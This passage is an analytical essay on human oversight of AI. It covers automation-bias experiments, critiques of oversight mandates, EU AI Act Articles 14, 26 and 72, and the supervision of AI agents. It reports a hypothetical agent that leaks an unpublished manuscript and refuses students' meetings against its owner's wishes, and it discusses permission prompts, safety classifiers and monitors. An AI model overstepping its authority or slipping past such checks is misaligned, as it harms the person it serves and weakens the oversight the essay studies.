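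Vigilance can decline even in someone who is trying to pay attention. People watching for signals detect a smaller share of them as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer, a finding that *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes as well documented. Improving a machine makes its errors rarer, which makes them harder to catch and also weakens the incentive to watch for them.

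But people don't always defer to machines. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work that had been wrongly marked 5 out of 10. Each of the five answers was labelled correct or incorrect, so teachers could easily work out that the student deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

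When the suggested mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark. With the AI label the gap was about 1.6 points, and the researchers estimated the label's effect at 0.3 points in a regression, or 22 per cent of the colleague's gap. When the suggested mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. Teachers' deference to the AI was therefore a smaller problem than their deference to a suggested mark from either source. But if teachers are readier to believe a machine when it is harsh, some students will lose marks they deserved.

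### Risk scores in an experiment and in Kentucky

Many American courts use risk assessments when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. In June 2018, Green and Chen tested how people use these assessments, recruiting participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Their analysis covered 13,850 predictions from 554 participants. Each participant read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each was to be arrested again or miss a court date if released. The control group saw only the profiles, while the treatment group also saw a computer's risk score. Participants earned more money for more accurate predictions.

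When one defendant broke the terms of release and another did not, the score rated the first as riskier only about two times in three, which is typical of the tools courts use. Participants who saw the score still made less accurate predictions than it did. They also couldn't tell how well they were doing, and the more confident ones tended to perform worse.

Allowing participants to override the score also allowed racial prejudice to affect their decisions. The software did not use race, but participants could see each defendant's race, as judges can. The score had a 25.9 per cent stronger influence on participants when it suggested raising their estimate for a black defendant than for a white one. They were also 36.4 per cent more likely to depart from it towards higher risk when the defendant was black.

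In a second experiment, published in November 2019 as *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tried various ways of presenting the scores and added a task about loans. Almost every version made people more accurate than they were without the software. But no version led people to rely on the software more when it was accurate and less when it was not, and racial bias persisted throughout. The participants were lay people doing a short online task, so the results only suggest how judges might behave.

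Some evidence from real courts comes from Kentucky, which in 2011 began requiring judges to consult a risk assessment in every pretrial release decision. According to a field analysis that Green and Chen cite, the assessment recommended immediate release without bail money for 90 per cent of defendants, but the rate of such releases rose only to 35 per cent and then gradually fell back towards its earlier level.

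These judges had effective control and used it constantly. Their behaviour looks more like algorithm aversion, in which people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's, than rubber-stamping. But the figures can't be used to judge whether they were right to disagree, because a court can't find out whether a defendant it kept in jail would have committed another crime if released. Green and Chen needed to know what defendants did next, so their own experiment used only defendants whom courts had released.

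### Checking the work of language models

Code written by an AI agent usually runs and looks finished. In the main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people who knew Python each supervised an agent through six small tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two of them. In another two, its code failed an automatic check and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which passed the check but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

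Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

All the participants could edit, test or reject the code, so their failures were in monitoring. Those who fixed a defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who didn't (10.8 minutes against 5.8), and spent more of that time not typing. A company that logged keystrokes to check how well its programmers were supervising might therefore reward those who fix fewer defects.

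Participants seemed more alert after an obvious failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty. The main score counts only the defects people fixed, not how often they broke correct code.

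Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half received the advice unaltered, and the other half received advice with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

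The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70 per cent of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. The trial shows that flawed advice led to worse reasoning than unaltered advice, but it had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice would have done better alone.

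*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' accuracy before and after they saw a language model's answers. The 46 doctors, who worked in dermatology in 21 countries, answered questions alone, then saw the model's answers with sources and could change their own. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

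In this arrangement the machine is mostly checking the doctor. The test of how well the doctors checked the machine is the 48 decisions in which the doctor was right at first and the machine was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these. Before deciding, they had judged whether the sources supported the machine's answer. They kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the machine, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

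Sources were generally a useful guide, because the model was right more often when doctors judged that its sources supported its answer. This general reliability also made a misleading source dangerous. Giving an overseer more to inspect can improve her epistemic access in most cases but mislead her in the few where she most needs to disagree with the system.

The doctors also seem to have done worse than the model, as Green and Chen's participants did. On 192 questions that three doctors each rated, the published rates imply that the model alone was right about 88 per cent of the time. The doctors' 82.6 per cent covers a larger set of questions, so the comparison is rough. But it shows why the claim that doctors make AI safer needs separate evidence from the claim that AI helps doctors.

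### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) drew on research of this kind to examine the requirement for human oversight, which had become central to efforts to regulate governments' use of algorithms. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. According to Sterz and colleagues, he argued that there was little evidence that people could do the job these policies gave them, and that oversight could legitimise flawed systems. An agency that might otherwise have to defend a poor algorithm can point to the official who reviews its decisions. Green wanted institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

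The experiments support part of his case. People catch some errors, miss many, and often can't tell whether they have caught an error or missed one. The experiments also support a point that Sterz and colleagues attribute to critics of oversight. These critics say that organisations often introduce AI systems because they expect them to outperform human experts, and then appoint those same experts to correct the systems.

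The claim about legitimacy holds if an agency gets the same credit for a reviewer whether or not she improves its decisions, even if people have some skill at oversight. A clerk who approves everything would satisfy a rule that only requires a human signature. The EDPS similarly warns that organisations should not use a human in the process to deflect accountability for what their systems do.

Still, the argument is stronger against untested oversight than against human oversight in general. If an agency removes the reviewer but keeps a bad algorithm, the people the algorithm misjudges are worse off unless the reviewer was doing more harm than good. A reviewer may also be worth having for reasons other than accuracy, such as giving applicants someone to whom they can explain their circumstances. Agencies should still check whether their reviewers catch errors, so Green's demand for evidence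 seems right, and a well-run agency could meet it without giving up human oversight.

### Better jobs and better screens

Defenders of oversight reply that many of these failures come from poorly designed work. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for borderline cases or the kinds of answer on which the AI was weak. They also wanted a clearer explanation of their role and more insight into how the AI had reached its marks.

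Some designs change which cases people review. In one that Sterz and colleagues describe, the machine proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a probability fixed in advance. If the set has only one answer, the machine uses it. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, this produced more accurate decisions than letting people choose from all the possible answers. It also spares people the easy cases, but when the only answer in the set is wrong, nobody reviews it.

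The bank could also have one person flag decisions and another decide whether to reverse them. Its checker flagged 68 decisions, of which 30 were wrong. If a colleague reviewed only those 68, almost half would be errors, so she would find it easier to stay alert and her false alarms could do less damage. If she also recognised 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the right decisions, the bank would correct 18 errors and overturn one or two right decisions, leaving about 34 wrong decisions instead of 58. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a right decision that looked suspicious to the first checker may also look suspicious to the second.

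*Keeping an Eye on AI* recommends a different division of oversight, in which one person corrects single outputs as they appear, a developer watches for patterns over days or weeks and can retrain the system, and a compliance officer can compel changes. This would help with the lender's model that underrated people who had recently moved house, since no loan officer could see the pattern from her own files.

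Experiments on interfaces have had mixed results. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Some doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone. The confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be slight. The light may also turn green for a wrong recommendation when the other models share the error.

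*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a less successful attempt. After studying how people review an AI agent's steps, the researchers built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. In a workplace, that confidence might lead them to check less.

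Changing how the work is done may help more than changing the screen. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) compares two ways of using language models for social science, across 280 complete research runs. When the models worked without constraints, 72 per cent of runs had critical failures. The rate fell to 16 per cent when ordinary software handled the data and calculations, the models did only the reasoning, and people had to approve the work at three points. A smaller test suggested that the human approvals and the fixed calculations each helped, though much of the improvement may have come from the software, which prevented the models from making certain mistakes.

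### What a laboratory cannot show about rare failures

Errors were common in most of these experiments, because researchers need errors to study. The agent's first attempt was wrong in two thirds of the coding tasks, and in the medical trials the flawed advice was wrong half the time. By comparison, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra in about one in 1,600 simulated coding tasks. Someone who catches 39 per cent of frequent bugs during a single session might catch far fewer if bugs appeared once a month. She would also have more chances to raise false alarms, since almost everything she checked would be right.

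Laboratory experiments also can't easily reproduce the stakes of real decisions. The Greek teachers' reward was a 50-cent donation to charity, and nobody's grade depended on their answers. Real consequences might make people more careful, but they might also make them more reluctant to stop a production line or contradict a machine on which their employer has spent millions. An experiment that lasts an afternoon is too short for learned carelessness to develop.

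Experiments also need a large sample to show that an overseer rarely misses severe failures. To be 95 per cent confident that she misses fewer than one in 100, a researcher would have to see her catch about 300 in a row. If severe failures occur once in 10,000 decisions, she would have to check about three million decisions to encounter 300. Planting failures saves time, but it makes them more frequent than they are in real use. Catching unforeseen failures is one reason to have a human overseer, and planted failures can't test whether she would do so.

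*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares such tests with checklists that ask, for example, whether the overseer has had training and a stop button. A checklist is cheap, but the doctors in Pakistan could have ticked the box for training. Tests with real overseers give better evidence, but they are expensive, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. An organisation may also have to repeat them whenever the system or the staff change.

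Severe failures justify a lower threshold for intervening. If one decision in 10,000 is catastrophic, and missing it is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the two factors cancel out. The overseer should then intervene whenever what she sees would be more likely in a catastrophe than in normal operation. With the sensitivity of the bank's checker, she would catch about 84 per cent of catastrophes, but she would also needlessly stop about 1,600 of every 10,000 decisions. Few organisations would tolerate that for long, and her manager would probably tell her to intervene less often well before the first catastrophe occurred.

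## Whether Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires monitoring

Article 14 of the EU AI Act partly corresponds to Green's demand for evidence. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those that serve as safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices.

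The Act requires monitoring and divides the duties between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to make monitoring possible, Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor, and Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting data on how the system performs. None of these articles requires anyone to watch the system continuously, and one person may monitor the system while another has the power to stop it.

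### The wording of Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, but does not mention monitoring or intervention. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. "Effectively" therefore seems to refer to results, so a system that people can watch and stop but cannot make safer would not meet the requirement.

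Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build these measures in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A company that sells software for ranking emergency patients might build in an override button and also tell hospitals to have a second nurse check the lowest-ranked patients every hour.

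Paragraph 4 lists five things people assigned to oversight must be able to do. Paragraph 5 adds a check for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database.

| Provision | What it requires | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Not specified |
| 14(3) | Oversight measures match the risks, autonomy and context | Either or both |
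| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limitations and "duly monitor its operation" | Mostly monitoring |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Monitoring |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Monitoring |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | Effective |
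| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene or bring the system to a safe stop | Effective |
| 14(5) | Two people separately verify a biometric identification before the deployer acts on it | Both |

Point (a) involves some effective control because the overseer must be able to address anomalies as well as detect them. Point (b) is unusual because the overseer has to monitor her own judgement. The trial in Pakistan with doctors trained in AI suggests that knowing about AI's errors may not protect her much. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends a "forced error" mode to test whether users trust the system too much. This would work like the wrong dose in the pharmacist's queue.

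*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* sorts the five points in much the same way. It matches (a) and (c) to epistemic access, and (d) and (e) to causal power and self-control. It also criticises the list as a loose collection that mixes something very concrete, a stop button, with something vague, an understanding of the system's limitations. The list does not mention the system's input. A nurse might interpret a patient's ranking correctly and still have no way to see that a colleague had typed in another patient's blood pressure.

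AESIA's guide is less consistent about which kind of control matters. It restates paragraph 1 as a requirement that people can effectively *monitor* the system, though this wording may partly come from translation from Spanish. But it also says that points (d) and (e), the powers to override and stop, "absolutely determine the level of human oversight".

Paragraph 5 is stricter than the rest of the article. The deployer may not act on an identification until two competent people have confirmed it, so both are in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition. Suppose each rejects 60 per cent of false matches and 4 per cent of true ones, the same rates as the bank's checker. If their judgements are independent, 16 per cent of false matches get past both, compared with 40 per cent for one person alone. Together they also reject about 8 per cent of true matches instead of 4. The benefit would be smaller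 if the same blurred photograph misled both of them.

The check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match can do a great deal of harm in these areas. When the police identify someone from recordings rather than live, Article 26 still forbids them to base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

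### Being able to monitor and actually monitoring

Paragraph 4 governs how the provider supplies the system. Overseers must be "enabled" to monitor it, and the European Commission's non-binding summary likewise requires that people be *able* to monitor. Nothing in Article 14 obliges them to do so, so a provider can meet its obligation under paragraph 4 even if the overseers never monitor the system.

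The obligation to monitor is among the deployer's duties on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Paragraph 2 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and paragraph 5 requires it to monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use". *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian telecommunications regulator RTR, describes the same division of labour, in which providers supply the basic tools for oversight and deployers assign the people and monitor the system.

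The duty to monitor falls on the deployer as an organisation, and paragraph 3 leaves it free to organise its own resources. The hospital could therefore let a nurse override the rankings and have its IT department monitor them. If the department has reason to think that the software presents a risk as the Act defines it, the hospital must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must also suspend its use of the software, which requires it to exercise effective control and not only have it.

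But Article 26 contains no express duty to tell the nurse. The IT department might find that the software ranks patients slightly too low when they speak through an interpreter, and decide that the problem is too small to report. The nurse could allow for the error if she knew about it. The hospital's duty to give overseers the "necessary support" arguably covers this, but a hospital that overlooked it would keep the information away from the person who could act on it, as in the steel plant where the thermometer and the gas valve were in different buildings.

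The reference to instructions for use also makes the deployer depend on the provider to foresee problems. If the instructions tell the hospital to track software errors and waiting times, it might follow them and still not discover the problem with interpreters. Similarly, in April 2025 OpenAI measured many things about GPT-4o but not flattery.

If EU financial services law regulates the internal governance of a bank or other financial institution, the institution fulfils the Act's monitoring duty by complying with those rules. It must still assign competent overseers under paragraph 2. So the Act may add little to what a bank already does to find a pattern such as low scores for people who have recently moved house, although it does affect who may supervise the scoring.

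Article 72 requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, they must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that this monitoring is meant to let providers learn from how people use their systems and correct problems in good time.

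This partly closes the gap between the company that can retrain the triage software and the hospital that sees the patients. The provider's data must also allow it to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14. So the provider ought to check whether people can still oversee the system effectively. For example, if nurses at 20 hospitals had overridden none of 50,000 rankings, the provider would have reason to investigate whether the software was excellent or the override button was hard to find.

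### How closely someone has to watch

The Act does not explain what it means to "duly monitor" a system. It could mean watching in real time, checking a sample of outputs or reviewing logs afterwards.

Several parts of the text allow for more than real-time watching. Article 14(1) refers to the period in which the system is in use, which may last years, so a weekly review of logs falls within it. Point (a) refers to the system's "operation", not to each output. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months in most cases, which lets them look back for patterns. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also uses a broad concept of monitoring, in which people may observe individual outputs or aggregated behaviour, whether continuously, on a schedule or in response to an event.

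But point (d) requires that the overseer can override the output "in any particular situation", and someone who sees only monthly averages can't do that. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the Polish legal website In Principle, gives the example of an AI system that decides on employees' pay rises. Under the model it calls "human-in-command", overseers only check that the system keeps to a defined level of parity and do not analyse individual decisions. They might discover that women were getting smaller rises than men, but they would not discover that one employee had got nothing because the system had confused her with someone else.

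Together, points (a) and (d) therefore suggest that overseers need access to individual cases as well as the overall pattern. How closely they have to watch probably depends on how soon an error does harm and whether anyone can undo that harm. If the software sets a pay rise too low, the employer can correct it next month and add the arrears, so a regular review may be enough. If it wrongly ranks a patient last for treatment, the patient may suffer irreversible harm within an hour, and a regular review may come too late.

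Baum and Laux count review as synchronous if the person can intervene before the output takes effect. If a bank calculates its refusals on Monday but sends none until a reviewer has checked them on Friday, the review is synchronous "with latency". If the bank sends the refusals at once and reviews them on Friday, the review is asynchronous and can correct only the system's future behaviour. The bank might still reverse a refusal afterwards, which point (d) expressly mentions, but by then the applicant may have lost the house she wanted to buy.

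Sampling is also poor at catching rare errors. A reviewer who checks 100 randomly chosen decisions a week has about a one in ten chance of seeing an error that affects one decision in 1,000, and she then has to recognise it. Sampling is better for estimating how often a common error occurs, or for checking whether the rate has changed since the last update.

The five abilities in paragraph 4 apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues, who worked from a version of the Act approved shortly before its final adoption, conclude that providers need not implement every measure fully in every system, and that which measures apply, and how, depends on the case. They see the advantage of this flexibility but warn that it leaves companies uncertain about what the law requires. Some flexibility is necessary because, for example, an insulin pump that stops delivering insulin may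 not be in a safe state for long.

A provider would find it hard to defend leaving out monitoring on the ground that it, too, is sometimes disproportionate. The proportionality qualification appears only in paragraph 4, whereas paragraph 1 requires effective oversight of every high-risk system. The deployer's duty to monitor under Article 26 does not contain the qualification either. If errors do harm slowly, a provider could reasonably supply searchable logs instead of a live display, but if it supplied no means of monitoring, deployers could not meet that duty.

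### Is monitoring part of oversight by definition?

The Act does not define human oversight, and researchers disagree about whether monitoring belongs to it.

Baum and Laux say an overseer must be prepared, and in a position, to monitor and intervene. Taken literally, this requires only that she be in a position to monitor, much as Article 14 requires only that the system enable her to. A lifeguard asleep in his chair is in a position to watch the pool, but he is not prepared to rescue anyone, and Baum and Laux presumably mean "prepared" to exclude people like him. They argue that, on their understanding of oversight, Article 14 may protect people better than the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR does.

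*Keeping an Eye on AI*, written by a group that met in 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, goes further. It defines oversight as requiring one or more people to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. It lists three preconditions for successful monitoring: the information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. In the earlier cases, a clerk who saw only OQ's credit score lacked the information, the crew of the L-1011 near Miami did not notice the altitude alert, and the operators at Three Mile Island misinterpreted a full tank.

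Sterz and colleagues' condition of epistemic access requires an effective overseer to know what the system is doing and what risks there are. They seem to take the opposite view when they leave "monitoring system performance or making engineering decisions" out of oversight proper, but they are apparently excluding only a separate technical job, such as tracking a model's accuracy from month to month.

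The disagreement is narrower than it looks, but it could still matter to a hospital analyst whose job is to notice when the triage software becomes less accurate. The Dagstuhl group would call her work systemic oversight. The hospital must give her the necessary authority and support if she is an overseer under Article 26, but it may let her reports go unread if she is only a technician.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "supervision" as a general term for control and oversight. Control is operational and takes place before or during a system's use to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards or as part of governance, and it detects failures, corrects them or creates incentives to avoid them. On these definitions, pressing a stop button is control and reviewing last week's logs is oversight, whereas Article 14 calls both oversight.

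Their distinction depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In one of their examples, an inspector removes defective products from an automated production line. If the line includes the inspector, it is a control system with a human in the loop; otherwise, the inspector is overseeing it. Manheim and Homewood accept that this is a management decision, but they want companies to document how they supervise a system and what the supervision is meant to achieve. They also point out that oversight can prevent a failure only if someone can exercise control. For example, an alarm that detects a dangerous ranking cannot protect patients unless someone can change the ranking.

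None of these definitions binds a court. The dispute also matters less for high-risk systems, because point (a) lists the ability to monitor regardless of how "oversight" is defined.

### Safe limits or a watchful person

The best argument that monitoring is unnecessary comes from machines that people are comfortable leaving unmonitored. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel-injector pumps, which operate too quickly for a person to supervise. Engineers decide in advance what the pump may do and design it to stay within those limits. If everything the machine is allowed to do is safe, a person monitoring it would have no errors to catch and could only make things worse, because every intervention would be a false alarm.

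Some of the Act's wording supports this. Paragraph 3 lets providers build oversight measures into the system, and paragraph 2 focuses on the risks that remain despite other safeguards. If preset limits left no remaining risk, a provider could plausibly argue that very little monitoring was required.

However, Manheim and Homewood say that limits are enough without human oversight only if the designers have formally described all the relevant systems and every scenario in which the limits need to apply. That is routine for a fuel injector but much harder for software that deals with patients or job applicants. In an example from AESIA's guide, a faulty device misreads a patient's blood, so the AI system in a smart insulin pump proposes the wrong dose. No doctor reviews it, and the patient takes it. A maximum dose would prevent the largest overdoses, but it would still allow a dose that is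 normal when a patient's blood sugar is high and can be dangerous when it is low.

Point (a) refers to "unexpected performance", which people who set limits beforehand are least able to provide for. Baum and Laux also treat setting limits as a form of human involvement, rather than ordinary design, only if people can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits accordingly. Even someone who relies on limits therefore has to look at the results from time to time. Preset limits can reduce the monitoring that Article 14 requires, but they probably can't eliminate it.

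The case for monitoring is that the power to stop a system is useless if its holder doesn't know when to use it, as happened to the crew near Miami. If Article 14 contained only points (d) and (e), a provider could comply by adding a stop button to a system whose operation nobody could observe. Such a system would not meet the purpose in paragraph 2, because people couldn't tell when to press the button.

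This argument is convincing, but it shows only that the relevant information must reach the person with the power to act, not that she must gather it by watching. Under German law, the technical supervisor of a driverless shuttle can wait for the vehicle to alert her. Manheim and Homewood call a similar arrangement passive oversight, because people become involved only after software has flagged an anomaly.

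It is less clear that an alarm alone would satisfy point (a). An overseer who relies entirely on an alarm cannot detect the failures it misses. For example, Uber's car in Tempe gave no alert until a fifth of a second before it hit Elaine Herzberg. A provider would be more likely to comply if overseers could also examine the system's behaviour themselves, at least through its logs. AESIA sensibly suggests that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding the other checks and governance should be.

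Article 14 does not explicitly exempt anyone from monitoring, as the British Parliament did for passengers in self-driving cars. Its wording fits a hospital or a bank fairly well, but it is harder to apply to AI agents that act faster than anyone can follow.

### What applies in late 2026

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before the first high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators explained that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

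The amendment did not directly postpone Article 72, since it belongs to a different chapter. But it did postpone the rules under which most high-risk systems qualify as high-risk, and the requirements against which providers have to evaluate their systems. Post-market monitoring under the Act is therefore unlikely to have much practical effect before December 2027.

Many systems may remain exempt even after the postponed rules take effect, because the Act will generally apply to a high-risk system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same model under the same exemption. If a company launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never changes it significantly, an employer might still be using it in 2035 without any duty under the Act to monitor it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply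 by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must add AI requirements to the separate EU law on machinery, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect Articles 14 and 72 but need not reflect Article 26. The maker of an AI-controlled industrial robot will therefore have to track the robot's performance and make it possible to oversee, but the factory that uses it will not have the AI Act's duty to monitor it. Workplace safety law may fill some of this gap. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit how far Article 14 applies where existing product law gives equivalent protection.

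Companies will look to guidelines and standards for a more exact meaning of "duly monitor". The amended Act instructs the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26 but sets no deadline for them. It sets a deadline of 2 September 2027 for guidance and a template on providers' post-market monitoring plans. Providers will not have to use the template, whereas the original Act allowed the Commission to make a template binding.

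The relevant draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still under development in December 2025, according to AESIA, and the legislators were still citing delayed standards in July 2026. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. But Sterz and colleagues point out that a court could still examine whether the oversight was effective, and that a standard based on wording as vague as Article 14's might not survive that examination.

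## AI agents that act faster than anyone can watch

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, running programs or booking meetings, rather than only answering questions. Baum and colleagues imagine one that handles the correspondence of a university research leader. It deals with dozens of items an hour, sorting her messages, writing routine replies, arranging meetings, turning down unimportant requests and passing on whatever needs her attention.

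Over a week the agent refuses several meetings, each for a good reason: the slot is full, the agent doesn't know the person, or the topic is marginal. But students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have filled the diary, so they get a disproportionate share of the refusals. The leader regards supervising students as one of her main duties and would never have agreed to this. Similarly, the agent sends a confidential, unpublished manuscript to one colleague who asks for it, then to another, until half a dozen people have it.

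Having her approve each action would not have prevented this. At 40 items an hour, she would have 90 seconds for each and no time for research, and she would probably have approved the refusals anyway, because each was reasonable on its own. Weekly totals would not have helped much either. If the agent refused 30 of 80 requests that week, the figure would look normal for a busy academic, and it would be the same whether the agent had refused students or salesmen.

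The research leader is invented, but something similar happened in 2025 when the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, recount that Claude found drinks the staff wanted and adjusted its stock to suit them. It also gave discounts to employees who asked, none of which would have worried anyone on its own, and sold novelty metal cubes below cost. By the end of the month it had lost money.

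### What people do when an agent asks permission

The best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

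Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, while the testers caught six that it had missed. Adding the testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

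The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The comparison also covers only how often people and the software caught harmful commands, and leaves out how often they blocked safe ones. But the gap is so wide that these limitations probably don't explain all of it. In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and team subscribers, who no longer see most of the requests.

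People seem to judge better when they review something larger, such as a whole plan. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. This matters because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not compensate with more safeguards, and only 20 per cent of all respondents kept or audited a record of what their agents did. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Another said that following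 an agent too closely turned its user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

Experienced users tend to stop approving each action and instead step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next). Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which it may be, but an interruption shows only that the user noticed something, and 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

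Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found a similar rate of interruption in *SWE-chat*, an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns, but corrected or rejected its work after the turn was over in 45.7 per cent. Correcting work afterwards is reasonable for code, which a programmer can rewrite before anyone uses it, but it is too late for an email the agent has already sent.

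### Writing the agenda

Baum and colleagues conclude that oversight of such an agent has to start before it acts. The person it works for writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the conditions under which the agent may act, and revises it as she learns from the results.

A human secretary would need fewer instructions because he would learn from colleagues that students come first, and the leader could ask him whether he understood why. An agent has not learned the job this way, and talking to it may not change how it behaves. The owner therefore has to spell out her distal reasons, which are the broader plans, duties and values that a secretary would absorb at work.

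| Content | What it covers | Example for the correspondence agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and which purpose has priority | Answer routine mail within a day; protect time for research and supervision |
| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | May decline unsolicited media requests; may not send out unpublished manuscripts |
| Considerations | Values, duties and norms for cases the rules don't settle | Students depend on her supervision; collaborators trust her with their work |
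| Escalation triggers | When the agent must hand a decision back | An unfamiliar kind of request, high stakes, or a drift in the pattern of refusals |

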